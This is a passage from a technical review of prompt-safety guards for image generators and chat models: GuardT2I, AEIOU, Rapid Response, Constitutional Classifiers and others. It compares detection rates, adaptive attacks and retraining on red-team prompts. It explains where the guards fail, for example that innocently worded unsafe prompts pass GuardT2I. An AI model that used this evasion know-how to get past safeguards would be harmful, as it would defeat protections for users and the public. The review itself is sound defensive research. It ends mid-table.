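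A text classifier takes only the typed string as input. It has learned which words and phrases make a sentence unsafe, but a nonsense-token prompt may contain none of them, even though the generator's encoder turns it into a definite scene. Ordinary prompts don't have this gap between text and embedding, so a guard that measures the gap can in principle detect the attack without having been trained on an example.

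### From embedding to sentence

Yang and colleagues started with a pre-trained language model and inserted cross-attention, the operation in Latent Guard's added layer, into each of its blocks. The cross-attention brings in the embedding, so the model's next word depends on both the embedding and the words so far. Their formula uses the embedding as the query. Translation models usually do the reverse, taking the queries from the text written so far and the keys and values from the source.

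To make a training example, they ran a caption through the generator's text encoder and stored the resulting embedding together with the caption. The language model then had to recover the caption from the embedding. The training minimises the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₀, …, yₜ₋₁; e)

where yₜ is the correct token at position t, y₀ is a marker for the start of the sentence, e is the embedding, and the sum runs over all tokens of the caption. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each correct token.

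In the caption "A sailor watches a storm from the pier", many words could follow "A sailor watches a", and only the embedding distinguishes "storm" from "sunset". If training raises the probability the model gives "storm" from 0.05 to 0.6, that word's contribution to the loss falls from about 3.0 to 0.5. A word like "the" after "from" is easy to guess without the embedding, so it adds little to the loss. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from words that the model can only get from the embedding, which are the words a guard needs.

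During training, the model always receives the correct earlier words instead of its own predictions. This technique, called teacher forcing, compensates for information that the encoder may have lost when it compressed the prompt. In use, the correct words aren't available, so the model continues from its own output, extending the four most likely partial sentences at each step. A harmless prompt about a mountain view from a porch came back with "house" and "mountains" repeated. Mistakes like this may build up because the model is continuing from text that already contains an error.

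Yang and colleagues drew their 10 million captions at random from LAION-COCO, a collection of machine-written captions for 600 million web images. Schuhmann, Köpf and colleagues (2022), in *LAION COCO*, took the images from the English part of a larger collection, generated 40 captions for each with a captioning model, and used two versions of CLIP to pick the best one. They tuned the process to imitate MS COCO, a set of short photo descriptions written by people.

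These captions did not need to be labeled as safe or unsafe. Yang and colleagues deliberately used an unfiltered collection, which contains sexual and other unsafe captions, because a model never trained on such language could not use it in a translation. GuardT2I's training data therefore includes unsafe requests in plain words, but no disguised ones.

### Two checks on the translation

Yang and colleagues call the word search the Verbalizer. It blocks a prompt if the translation contains a word from a list the developer maintains. The list Yang and colleagues used has about two dozen entries, nearly all sexual. It includes "breast" and "blow", so the Verbalizer could block a caption about roast chicken breast if the search ignores context.

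To compare the two texts, the guard uses Sentence-BERT, an existing model that turns each text into an embedding, and measures the cosine similarity between the embeddings. The guard blocks the prompt if the similarity is below a threshold or if the other check flags it.

In Yang and colleagues' published examples, a prompt about a teddy bear in a birthday hat comes back word for word and scores 1.00. "An image of a birthday gift certificate" comes back as "an image of a gift certificate for a birthday" and scores 0.98. The garbled porch sentence still scores 0.90. Five attack prompts score between 0.01 and 0.10, and their translations are openly sexual.

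An ablation gives a different impression of the guard than those five, which make it look like a tool for revealing hidden requests. The table shows the AUROC in percent for each check alone and for both together. I2P is a collection of about 4,700 unsafe prompts that people wrote and shared in online communities, and "I2P, sexual" is a sample of 200 of them.

| Attack collection | Similarity only | Word list only | Both |
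|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 97.39 | 53.30 | 97.86 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 97.17 | 80.20 | 98.86 |
| I2P, sexual | 91.42 | 53.25 | 93.05 |
| I2P, all themes | 92.41 | 51.85 | 92.56 |

A word list gives only a yes or a no, and for a check of that kind the AUROC has a simple form:

AUROC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

An AUROC of 80.20% on MMA-Diffusion means that the list's flagging rate was about 60 percentage points higher for attack prompts than for harmless ones. The difference was about 7 points on SneakyPrompt and about 4 on I2P as a whole. So translations of MMA-Diffusion prompts often contained a listed word, but translations from the other two collections rarely did. I2P's result is low partly because it also covers violence, hate and self-harm, which the list leaves out, but this does not explain the weak result on its sexual prompts.

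GuardT2I relies almost entirely on the similarity check, which doesn't measure whether a prompt is safe. A low score means only that the translation differs from the prompt. An attack can cause this, but so can a poor translation of a harmless prompt.

Neither check has to delay the user, because GuardT2I runs alongside the generator and stops it if necessary. Yang and colleagues found that it responded to an attack prompt about 300 times faster than Stable Diffusion's own image checker, which has to wait for all 50 denoising steps.

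### Results on six attack collections

Yang and colleagues compared GuardT2I with five filters that work on the typed text: the moderation services of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and two open-source classifiers. The attack prompts came from six collections, including 91 prompts from SneakyPrompt and 1,000 from MMA-Diffusion, all of which had already succeeded against Stable Diffusion. The table shows the AUROC in percent.

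| Filter | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | I2P, sexual | I2P, all themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 98.50 | 73.02 | 99.35 | 95.68 | 91.93 | 84.60 |
| Microsoft Azure | 81.89 | 90.66 | 99.42 | 81.90 | 55.04 | 54.25 |
| AWS Comprehend (Amazon) | 97.09 | 97.33 | 98.76 | 91.51 | 69.67 | 70.50 |
| NSFW-text-classifier | 85.80 | 97.78 | 64.34 | 57.97 | 66.98 | 65.39 |
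| Detoxify | 75.10 | 79.27 | 96.27 | 82.22 | 54.63 | 51.83 |
| GuardT2I | 97.86 | 98.86 | 99.91 | 98.36 | 93.05 | 92.56 |

OpenAI's service had a slightly higher AUROC than GuardT2I on SneakyPrompt, 98.50% compared with 97.86%. On MMA-Diffusion, its AUROC fell to 73.02%, while GuardT2I's was 98.86%. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to the fixed boundaries that a classifier learns, which let it handle prompts that resemble its training data but give it trouble with others. Wang and colleagues also point out that SneakyPrompt searches for alternative wordings of a request, whereas MMA-Diffusion optimises the prompt directly against the encoder. A SneakyPrompt attack may therefore leave much of the original sentence readable, which makes it easier for a text classifier to detect.

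However, the explanation does not fit all five text filters. Amazon's service and NSFW-text-classifier have no access to the encoder, yet they reached 97.33% and 97.78% on MMA-Diffusion, close to GuardT2I. Suggestive fragments may survive in the scrambled text, or these classifiers may give high scores to text that looks broken. Scoring broken text highly would raise their AUROC because, as in Latent Guard's tests, only the unsafe prompts contained gibberish.

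GuardT2I is more consistent than the other filters. Its AUROC averages 96.77% and never falls below 92.56%, while each of the others drops below 75% on at least one collection. It also stayed above 90% on five non-sexual themes in I2P, where Microsoft's service and NSFW-text-classifier scored close to chance.

GuardT2I's false positive rate is less impressive. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unsafe prompts, it blocked 19.26% of harmless ones on average. The first version of the study reports rates between 6% and 7% for SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion, 25.5% for the sexual prompts from I2P, and 35.0% for I2P as a whole. If 1,000 of a service's 100,000 prompts were unsafe, GuardT2I would catch 950 of them and, at the average rate, block about 19,000 harmless prompts. The average attack success rate was 11.68%.

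Even these rates may be too favourable. For the harmless half of each test, Yang and colleagues used captions from LAION-COCO that they had held out of training. These captions came from the same captioning program as the training data and had the same style, which differs from how real users write. The test set for SneakyPrompt also contained only 91 harmless captions, so each one wrongly flagged adds over a percentage point to the false positive rate.

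### An attacker who knows the guard

Yang and colleagues also tested GuardT2I against an adaptive attack, which the tests of Latent Guard did not include. They assumed that the attacker has full knowledge of GuardT2I and tries to get past it while still producing an unsafe picture.

The design makes it hard for such an attacker to get the unsafe picture without being caught. The generator draws that picture only if the prompt's embedding lies close to that of an unsafe request. But the translator is then likely to produce a plain description of the request, and the typed prompt has to resemble this description closely to pass the similarity check, which means it no longer disguises the request. The translation may also contain words from the list. If the attacker moves the embedding away from the unsafe request to get a more innocent translation, the picture becomes less like what the attacker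 wanted.

At most 16% of the adaptive attacks succeeded, though the rate rose to 24% when Yang and colleagues doubled the attack's effort. The prompts that got through also tended to produce poorer images, as one would expect from a compromise between the two aims.

This is good evidence that nonsense-token attacks on GuardT2I take a lot of effort. It doesn't show where the success rate would level off, since doubling the effort raised it by half. An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 16% of the time, five attempts would give a 58% chance of at least one success. Other people can also copy a prompt that works.

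The attacker's difficulty comes from needing a prompt that differs from its translation. Describing an unsafe scene in readable, innocent words avoids this difficulty, because a faithful translation would match the prompt.

### Harmless prompts that translate badly

The similarity check assumes that harmless prompts come back nearly unchanged. But Yang and colleagues report that prompts with rare terms sometimes come back altered, so the guard blocks them. They consider these false alarms less serious because the generator has trouble drawing rare terms anyway.

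Qi and colleagues tested the assumption on two collections of harmless captions from outside GuardT2I's training data. GuardT2I let through only 27.17% of the captions from Conceptual Captions, which come from the web, and 52.34% of those from MS COCO. The three commercial services let through at least 96% of each collection. Qi and colleagues were presenting a rival guard, and a more lenient threshold would have let more captions through. Still, the captions described everyday scenes, such as a lady flying a kite in a park, so rare terms that are hard to draw can't explain most of these errors.

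The training captions partly explain this. They come from LAION-COCO, which imitates the style of MS COCO, and GuardT2I did better on MS COCO than on ordinary web captions. But it still blocked nearly half of the MS COCO captions, so style can't be the only cause. A strict threshold is another likely cause.

The way LAION-COCO was made also suggests why rare terms cause trouble. Schuhmann and colleagues show a web image whose original caption listed a ring's brand, its grade of silver and several occasions for wearing it. The captioning model replaced this with "An open ring with two hearts on it". A translator trained on millions of such captions has little exposure to product names, technical vocabulary or artists' names. It may replace such a term in a prompt with a more common word, which lowers the similarity between the prompt and its translation.

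GuardT2I probably works less well on prompts in languages other than English, though this is an inference from its design, not a test result. Because the training captions are in English, even a perfect translation of a Spanish prompt's embedding would be an English sentence. The guard would then have to recognise that the two sentences mean the same thing, which an English-only similarity model could not do reliably. The encoder may also represent the Spanish prompt less accurately, which would make the translation worse. A prompt that mixes languages could fail in the same way, since the translator was not trained to write such mixtures.

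Dialect poses a milder version of the problem. Kim and colleagues found that text filters respond to surface features of a dialect instead of the meaning of the prompt. GuardT2I works from the embedding, which might help, but its translator would tend to turn dialect into the standard English of its captions. The similarity check could then treat the difference in wording as a sign of an attack if the similarity model doesn't recognise the two versions as paraphrases.

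### Unsafe prompts that translate well

An obfuscated prompt tests the opposite assumption, that translation will reveal an unsafe request. Suppose a prompt uses innocent words to describe a scene that would look unsafe, and the encoder represents those words faithfully. The translation should then be as innocent as the prompt, and both checks should pass it. This prediction also follows from the design, and some published results fit it.

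Yang and colleagues show one such failure, in which GuardT2I classified a human-written prompt from I2P as normal although it produced a shocking, fake news-style picture of Donald Trump. The prompt was readable as typed, with no hidden wording for the translation to reveal.

In tests by Qi and colleagues, GuardT2I missed more reworded prompts than nonsense-token prompts. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts it let through.

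| Collection | Kind of prompt | Missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ART's dataset, sexual | Reworded | 26.33 |
| ART's dataset, other themes | Reworded | 31.24 |
| I2P, sexual | Reworded | 25.46 |
| I2P, other themes | Reworded | 33.68 |
| SneakyPrompt | Reworded | 6.50 |
| MMA-Diffusion | Nonsense tokens | 17.70 |
| P4D | Nonsense tokens | 11.01 |
| Ring-A-Bell, sexual | Nonsense tokens | 0.82 |
| Ring-A-Bell, other themes | Nonsense tokens | 2.27 |

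SneakyPrompt is the one reworded collection on which the similarity check works well. Qi and colleagues class it as rewording because it replaces sensitive terms with other expressions, but an automated search finds those expressions and the results may not read naturally, which would explain the difference.

These miss rates look worse when compared with the false alarms from the same tests. GuardT2I blocked 73.67% of the sexual prompts from ART's dataset, but also 72.83% of the harmless Conceptual Captions. At that threshold, its decision gave almost no information about which of the two collections a prompt came from. The decision was at least somewhat informative for Ring-A-Bell's sexual prompts, more than 99% of which it blocked.

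Yang and colleagues still measured an AUROC above 92% on I2P, probably because of the harmless prompts in their test. These were short machine-written photo captions, which rarely contain the artists' names and style terms that people often add to prompts they share online. The translator would reproduce the captions almost perfectly and have trouble with the online prompts in I2P, whether or not their content was unsafe. The word list's score of 51.85% on I2P fits this explanation, because it means the translations seldom exposed a forbidden word. A fair test would compare I2P with harmless prompts from the same online communities.

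### The case for training without attack prompts

GuardT2I's training has a practical advantage because Yang and colleagues could draw on 600 million captions that needed no labels. Public collections of automated attacks are small, and attack prompts go out of date when somebody invents a new search method.

A nonsense-token attack succeeds only if the encoder gives the string an unsafe meaning, whichever program found the string. In theory, a translator that handles embeddings well in general should therefore cope with attacks developed after it was trained. GuardT2I's results on MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D support this, as does the low success rate of the adaptive attacks. The same theoretical argument applies to Latent Guard.

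That argument covers only attacks that create a gap between the typed text and the embedding, not unsafe requests that look innocent in both. Training the translator on more captions would not help, because a better translator would reproduce the innocent wording more exactly and make the prompt more likely to pass. Blocking such a prompt requires information about which innocent-looking descriptions lead to unsafe pictures, and red-team data is an obvious source.

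The developers of GuardT2I trained it without attack prompts, but they knew about attacks. Three of the five, Yang, Gao and Xu, had helped create MMA-Diffusion. They knew from that work that a nonsense string can share an embedding with an explicit request, and they built the guard around this fact.

Leaving out attack data makes the choice of harmless data more important. GuardT2I treats a bad translation as suspicious, so the captions in its training set effectively define what counts as normal. An ordinary classifier can also flag harmless prompts that differ from its training data, but it at least receives examples of what it should block. To reduce GuardT2I's false alarms, a developer would probably do best to retrain the translator on harmless prompts from real users, including those with style terms, product names and other languages. Nobody would need to label these prompts as safe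 or unsafe, so the method would keep its main advantage.

### Updating the word list and the threshold

A developer can update GuardT2I without retraining it by editing its word list, and the changes take effect immediately. Yang and colleagues recommend adding terms such as "Donald Trump" to address failures like the fake news picture. GuardT2I checks the list against its translation of the prompt, which tends to use common photo-caption words, so one entry may catch many unusual spellings and wordings. The list matches only exact words, whereas Latent Guard's can match related words through their embeddings.

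A blocklist entry for an explicit sexual term will block few legitimate prompts, but an entry for a politician's name blocks every harmless picture of that person, including those a newspaper might want. The list cannot block fake news about someone while still allowing a portrait.

The developer can also change the similarity threshold. Raising it catches attack prompts that are closer to their translations, but it blocks more harmless prompts. At 0.95, for example, the guard would reject the prompt about the view from the porch, which scored 0.90. As with other published guards, the developer would have to choose the threshold using real traffic.

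When a red team reports a prompt that got through, the stored translation helps the developer decide between these options. If the translation names the forbidden subject, a new list entry will stop this prompt and others like it. If it is only garbled, a stricter threshold may help. If it is fluent, innocent and close to what the user typed, neither change can block the prompt without also blocking harmless ones.

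To address such failures, Yang and colleagues also suggest active learning, in which the guard would learn repeatedly from feedback on its mistakes. For missed attacks, this would mean training the guard on red-team data, which it was designed to work without.

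## AEIOU: adding red-team prompts to a guard's training data

The GuardT2I paper suggested that a guard could learn from the attacks it missed. Wang and colleagues tested this with AEIOU, training one version of the guard with attack prompts and another without. They then updated the guard with 25 prompts that had got past it. Their paper first appeared in December 2024, and the current version, from October 2026, covers five attack methods.

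### A direction in every attention head

A text encoder processes a prompt in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, each of which gathers information from the prompt's tokens and adds its result to the layer's output. The smallest encoder that Wang and colleagues used, from CLIP, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

AEIOU takes each head's output at the token that marks the end of the prompt. In CLIP, this token summarises the whole text. In T5, a text encoder that newer generators use, every position can draw on the whole prompt, and Wang and colleagues found that the last token works there too.

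The design assumes that a head's output is roughly a sum of concepts, each with its own direction. If unsafe content has a direction, the guard can measure how far a prompt's output extends along it. To find this direction, Wang and colleagues run harmless and unsafe prompts through the encoder and apply linear discriminant analysis, an old statistical method for separating two groups. It looks for a line on which the two groups' averages are far apart while the members of each group stay close together. The solution is

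u = S⁻¹(μ_unsafe − μ_safe)

where μ_unsafe and μ_safe are the average outputs for the two groups, and S describes how widely the prompts scatter around their own group's average. Multiplying by the inverse of S reduces the influence of features that vary a lot within each group, such as a prompt's style.

In the standard method, S is a matrix:

S = Σ (c − μ)(c − μ)ᵀ

Here c is the head's output for one training prompt, μ is the average output for that prompt's group, and the sum runs over both groups. Wang and colleagues print S as a sum of squared distances, which is a single number, so dividing by it would leave u pointing along the plain difference between the two averages.

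To score a new prompt, the guard projects its output c in each head onto that head's direction and averages the results over all heads:

head score = (c · u) / ‖u‖

score = average of all head scores

Suppose that a head outputs two numbers, the first depending mostly on a prompt's style and the second mostly on its content. Four harmless training prompts give (−3, −1), (1, −1), (−1, −2) and (−1, 0), and four unsafe ones give (−1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (−1, −1) and (1, 1), which differ by (2, 2). The total scatter is 16 for the first number and 4 for the second, and the cross terms are zero. Dividing the difference by the scatter gives the direction (2/16, 2/4), or (0.125, 0.5), which weights content four times as heavily as style.

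A new unsafe prompt with the output (−2, 1) then has a head score of (−0.25 + 0.5)/0.515, or about 0.49. The plain difference between the averages would have given it −0.71. If two other heads score the prompt at 0.80 and −0.15, its overall score is 0.38.

A positive score should mean that a prompt is unsafe, but Wang and colleagues had to move the threshold away from zero by 1% to 3%, depending on the encoder. They suspect that their training prompts don't fully represent the unsafe prompts people write.

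A developer can also compute separate directions for categories such as violence or self-harm and use the highest category score. This raised the catch rate for prompts about illegal activities from 93.4% to 97.3% and for self-harm from 97.6% to 99.5%, but slightly lowered the rates for hate and harassment. Wang and colleagues attribute the decreases to overlapping vocabulary and uneven data.

The guard can use the same directions to estimate how much each token contributed to the score, which helps explain its decision. When Wang and colleagues deleted the tokens identified this way from 100 unsafe prompts, the number that produced unsafe pictures fell from 87 to 5. A developer could use these estimates to find out why the guard missed an unsafe prompt or blocked a safe one.

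### Training with and without attack prompts

Wang and colleagues drew 2,000 training prompts at random from their collection and tested the guard on the rest. The standard version's training set included some prompts from all five attack methods, probably one or two hundred in total. They trained the other version only on harmless captions and ordinary unsafe prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each version flagged. JPA is another automated attack, and the I2P prompts are split by severity.

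| Test prompts | Trained with attack prompts | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 99.89 | 99.11 |
| SneakyPrompt | 99.03 | 98.06 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| JPA | 98.92 | 98.52 |
| P4D | 99.11 | 99.38 |
| I2P, milder | 96.52 | 96.80 |
| I2P, more severe | 98.58 | 98.91 |
| All unsafe prompts (TPR) | 98.33 | 98.29 |
| Harmless captions (FPR) | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The differences are tiny. The SneakyPrompt percentages are consistent with a test set of 103 prompts, so the gap of about one point is a single prompt. On P4D and both parts of I2P, the version trained without attack prompts did slightly better. The standard version also had an advantage in this comparison, since only its training data included examples of the attacks in the test.

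Wang and colleagues explain the result by arguing that an attack works only if the encoder gives the prompt an unsafe meaning. The same argument supports Latent Guard and GuardT2I.

The harmless test prompts suggest another explanation. They are all MS COCO captions, and Wang and colleagues removed any that contained a sensitive word. Most of the unsafe prompts came from online prompt collections, message boards and attack programs, so they look quite different from the captions. A guard could catch many of them by flagging text that doesn't read like a photo caption. This would work on attack prompts whether or not the encoder gave them an unsafe meaning.

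Style can't fully explain the guard's results. 1,143 of the unsafe prompts came from LAION-COCO, whose captions imitate those of MS COCO, and the version trained without attack prompts still flagged 99.79% of those in the test. But these are ordinary unsafe captions, mainly sexual, so they don't show how the guard recognises attack prompts.

The T5 results fit the explanation based on style. MMA-Diffusion's prompts were tuned against CLIP, so a different encoder probably wouldn't represent the same hidden meaning. Yet AEIOU flagged 99.56% of them when it used T5. The training data for that version included attack prompts, so AEIOU may have learned to flag garbled text. Some of the prompts may also contain readable unsafe fragments.

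*Seeing It Before It Happens* has a similar limitation, since its detector trained on 1,400 prompts from I2P and 1,400 MS COCO captions.

The same doubt applies to the false positive rates. On a service with 100,000 prompts, 1,000 of them unsafe, the standard version would block about 840 harmless prompts and the other version about 860, assuming users write like COCO's annotators and never use a sensitive word innocently. The guard would probably block harmless prompts from a medical illustrator or a horror novelist far more often.

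Even if the guard relies on meaning alone, this test could hardly have shown a benefit from training on attack prompts, because the version trained without them already caught at least 98% of the prompts from every attack. A harder test would be needed to tell the two versions apart.

### How many training prompts it takes

Wang and colleagues also trained AEIOU on much smaller sets, each half harmless and half unsafe.

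| Training prompts | TPR (%) | FPR (%) | TPR at 1% FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.71 | 2.78 | 84.95 |
| 50 | 93.56 | 1.64 | 91.57 |
| 100 | 96.05 | 1.80 | 93.51 |
| 500 | 98.24 | 0.91 | 98.29 |
| 1,000 | 98.33 | 0.96 | 98.33 |

Adding training prompts beyond about 500 made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should improve the quality and coverage of the prompts instead of adding more similar ones.

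AEIOU caught 92% of the unsafe prompts after training on only five harmless and five unsafe ones. This is convenient for a developer with little data, but it would also be expected if the harmless and unsafe prompts in the collection differ in an obvious way. Five unsafe prompts can't cover sex, violence, hate and self-harm in any detail.

For the ten-prompt result, a matrix S estimated from the prompts would have no inverse, because a head's output contains more than ten numbers. The code must therefore either use a standard workaround, such as adding a small constant to the matrix, or follow the printed formula, which uses a single number.

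### An update with 25 attack prompts

The adaptive tests were harder for AEIOU. Wang and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 100 unsafe requests and had three people judge the pictures by majority vote. In the first test, the attacker could only submit prompts and look at the results. SneakyPrompt succeeded on 46 of the 100 requests when the generator had only a word filter, and on none when AEIOU was added. SneakyPrompt replaces only a few tokens, which isn't enough to change the overall meaning that AEIOU measures.

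In the second test, the attacker had a copy of the text encoder and knew how AEIOU works. Wang and colleagues adapted MMA-Diffusion to search for prompts with both the intended meaning and a low AEIOU score. The attack succeeded with 28 of the 100 requests, compared with 75 against the word filter alone. It also needed nearly 50 gigabytes of graphics memory, up from less than 10, so an ordinary gaming card would not be enough.

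They then collected prompts that had got past the guard and produced unsafe pictures, added 25 of them to the training data, and recomputed the directions. Because successful attacks were slow to find, they gave each prompt a weight of 50. The weights enter the average for the unsafe group:

μ_unsafe = Σ wₖcₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is 50 for an attack prompt and 1 for any other. The scatter S uses the same weights. For this guard, a weight of 50 has the same effect as putting 50 copies of the prompt into the training set. The update only recomputes the averages and S for each head, so it needs no lengthy training.

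| Guard | Success rate, human judges (%) | Success rate, automatic judge (%) | Similarity to the original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter only | 75 | 79 | 0.93 |
| AEIOU | 28 | 31 | 0.89 |
| AEIOU with 25 attack prompts added | 6 | 7 | 0.85 |

The success rate fell by more than three quarters, too large a drop to be chance with 100 requests. The successful attack prompts were also less similar to the original requests (last column), so the attacker had to give up more of the intended meaning to succeed.

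This is direct evidence that attack data can help an image generator's prompt filter, but it is narrow because the improvement came against the same method that had supplied the new training prompts. Wang and colleagues tried only one other attack on the updated guard, SneakyPrompt. It failed every time, as it had against the original AEIOU, so that test could not show an improvement. The 25 added prompts may have come from the same 100 requests, since the original run produced about that many successes. In that case, part of the improvement could be memorization.

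Wang and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for the updated guard. A random draw of 2,000 prompts from their collection contains 500 to 600 unsafe ones. If the update started from a set like this, the 25 attack prompts, counting as 1,250, made up about 70% of the weight given to unsafe prompts. The guard would then learn what counts as unsafe mainly from one attack.

The two-number example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an attack prompt with the output (3, −1) gets past the guard, and the developer adds it to the unsafe group with a weight of 1 or 4. A weight of 4 gives it half the group's total weight. The table shows the head scores, with positive scores counting as unsafe.

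| Prompt | Output | Before the update | Weight 1 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompt | (3, −1) | −0.24 | 0.65 | 1.29 |
| Harmless training prompt | (1, −1) | −0.73 | −0.36 | −0.06 |
| New harmless prompt | (2, −1) | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| New unsafe prompt | (−2, 1) | 0.49 | −0.14 | −0.61 |

After the update, the guard catches the attack but relies more on style. It blocks a harmless prompt it used to pass and misses an unsafe one it used to catch. A higher weight makes both errors worse. A real head's output has many more numbers, which gives the update more ways to make the guard catch the attack without changing its decisions on other prompts, so the damage may be small in practice. A developer can find out only by testing the updated guard on harmless prompts and other attacks.

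Wang and colleagues also stopped the adaptive attack without using attack prompts. They combined the original AEIOU with ESD, a version of the generator retrained so that it has difficulty drawing unsafe content. ESD alone let through 10 of the 100 requests, and the two together let through none, a better result than the update achieved.

### Rapid Response: variants instead of copies

The closest controlled experiment on retraining a guard is *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which studied chat models. It tested how well a guard can block a whole class of jailbreaks after its developers have seen only a few. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. The comparison between training methods is still useful, but the success rates are of historical interest because the protected models, including GPT-4o, are now old.

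The researchers used six kinds of attack, including role-play, coded text and conversations that escalate gradually. For each kind, they picked between 1 and 25 successful jailbreaks and had a language model write about 1,000 variants that kept the original strategy but asked for something else. They mixed these with an equal number of harmless queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a text classifier with eight billion parameters. They then reset the classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data the same as before.

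After retraining on one observed jailbreak per attack, the guard cut the success rate of the same attacks by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions that were not in the training data, such as text in a different code, by a factor of more than 15. The guard therefore learned something general about each kind of attack, though it was better at recognising the exact forms it was trained on.

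Peng and colleagues also tried four defences that needed fewer resources. In one, a language model wrote text-matching patterns for each jailbreak. After one example, these patterns cut the success rate of the observed attacks by a factor of more than 15, but they did much worse on the altered versions. A developer who blocks a reported image prompt by its exact wording should expect the same problem.

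One of their experiments is directly relevant to AEIOU's weights. They varied the number of machine-written variants and kept the training set the same size by repeating examples. With no variants, the guard trained on many copies of one jailbreak per attack, and 12% of the test attacks succeeded. With the full set of variants, about 1.3% did. Repeating an example gives it more weight in training, but the guard can't learn from identical copies which parts of the example can change.

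By this logic, Wang and colleagues might have gained more from 1,250 different attack prompts than from 25 prompts with a weight of 50, but the additional prompts would be hard to get. A language model can rewrite a role-play prompt, but it can't easily write a new nonsense string that a particular encoder will map to an unsafe request. To get more of these strings, the developer would have to run the attack program again on other requests, which is the slow step that the weights were meant to avoid. Obfuscated prompts are in ordinary language, so machine-written variants should work better for them.

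Some of the variants in *Rapid Response* were faulty. In one, the language model was supposed to encode a harmful request but replaced it with a question about how to ensure secure access to a network. The attack success rate was roughly 40% lower when the strongest model wrote the variants than when the weakest did, though it didn't fall steadily as the models got stronger. For image prompts, a developer could generate a picture from each variant and drop the variants that no longer produce unsafe content.

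Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly after fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this was probably partly because the test queries came from WildChat, which had also supplied the harmless training data.

### Later guards that learn from attacks

Several of the same researchers later built a guard at Anthropic that was trained on many attack styles before release. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from written rules about what is allowed and forbidden. Language models used these rules to write harmful and harmless examples, which the researchers then translated, paraphrased and combined with known jailbreak techniques. They also added attacks from automated red teaming.

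An early version of this guard withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the harmless rules, adjusted the thresholds and added more kinds of rewriting. A system using the new version blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts built with techniques absent from the guard's training rewrites, compared with 14% without the guard, and the refusal rate rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Adding more kinds of rewriting generally improved the results, in line with the finding about variants.

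A guard trained only before release becomes outdated. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 95.8% over the whole period. Weekly retraining raised this to 99.7%, and the result was the same whether people or the previous week's detector labelled the new data.

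A guard can label its own training data with no extra effort, but this works only while attacks change slowly. If an attack is new enough to get past the guard, the guard will also label it as harmless, and the next version will be trained on that mistake. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers weren't adapting to the detector. The guard would have mislabeled all 25 prompts in AEIOU's update, because it had scored every one of them as safe.

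*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a guard that detects prompts that differ from its training data and updates a small part of its parameters when it finds one. The guard needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance on a new attack, compared with four for Llama Guard, and kept an F1 score of about 85% on ordinary data.

This method depends on attacks looking unusual. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested AdaptiveGuard on political misinformation written in plain language, and its F1 score was 19%. Nothing about the prompts' form triggered an update. An image prompt that describes an unsafe scene in everyday words could also get past such a detector.

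Ming and colleagues run their own system at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Employees confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which language models turn into about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless. For a new kind of jailbreak, the system rewrites harmless requests in the attack's style so that the guard doesn't learn to block the style itself. AEIOU's update included no such requests, which would have addressed the problem in the two-number example, where a harmless prompt is blocked because its style resembles the attack's.

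Each update at Sangfor takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff had to take over. The models that write the samples are weak in such languages.

Other recent systems automate the search for new attacks. *DARWIN* (2026) pairs a guard with an attack program that keeps evolving, and trains the guard on the results. It reports an average catch rate of 95.0% across nine test collections. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) collects jailbreaks from websites and research papers and updates its knowledge base with them. In a test with ten kinds of jailbreak, it detected 93.1% of attacks from the prompt alone.

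The guard most like AEIOU also comes from Anthropic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on a chat model's internal numbers. Like AEIOU, it computes a weighted sum of numbers the model already produces, so it needs almost no extra computation. It worked best when it used all of the model's layers. They tested it more strictly than AEIOU's update was tested, using about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts had never been part of the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded.

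In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Together they refused 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic. The two tended to make different mistakes, which is a reason to combine a guard like AEIOU with one that reads the text or inspects the picture.

### Which examples should count most

AEIOU's update gave the most weight, 50, to attacks that the guard had missed. Peng and colleagues instead gave more weight to harmless queries in one of their defences, a simple classifier on prompt embeddings, where each harmless query counted five times as much as a jailbreak. This makes the classifier less likely to block ordinary users, whereas AEIOU's weighting helps the guard catch the same attacks if they are repeated. Neither study compared different weights, so these values are not recommendations.

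Ming and colleagues compared training on all 4,000 samples, on the hard ones alone, and on the hard ones plus some easy ones. They classed a sample as hard if the current guard got it wrong, or was uncertain about it, in eight attempts. When mixing hard and easy samples, they kept more easy samples from whichever category, harmful or harmless, the guard already handled better.

| Threat and training mixture | New samples | TPR (%) | FPR (%) |
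|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling, before the update | – | 42.58 | 17.79 |
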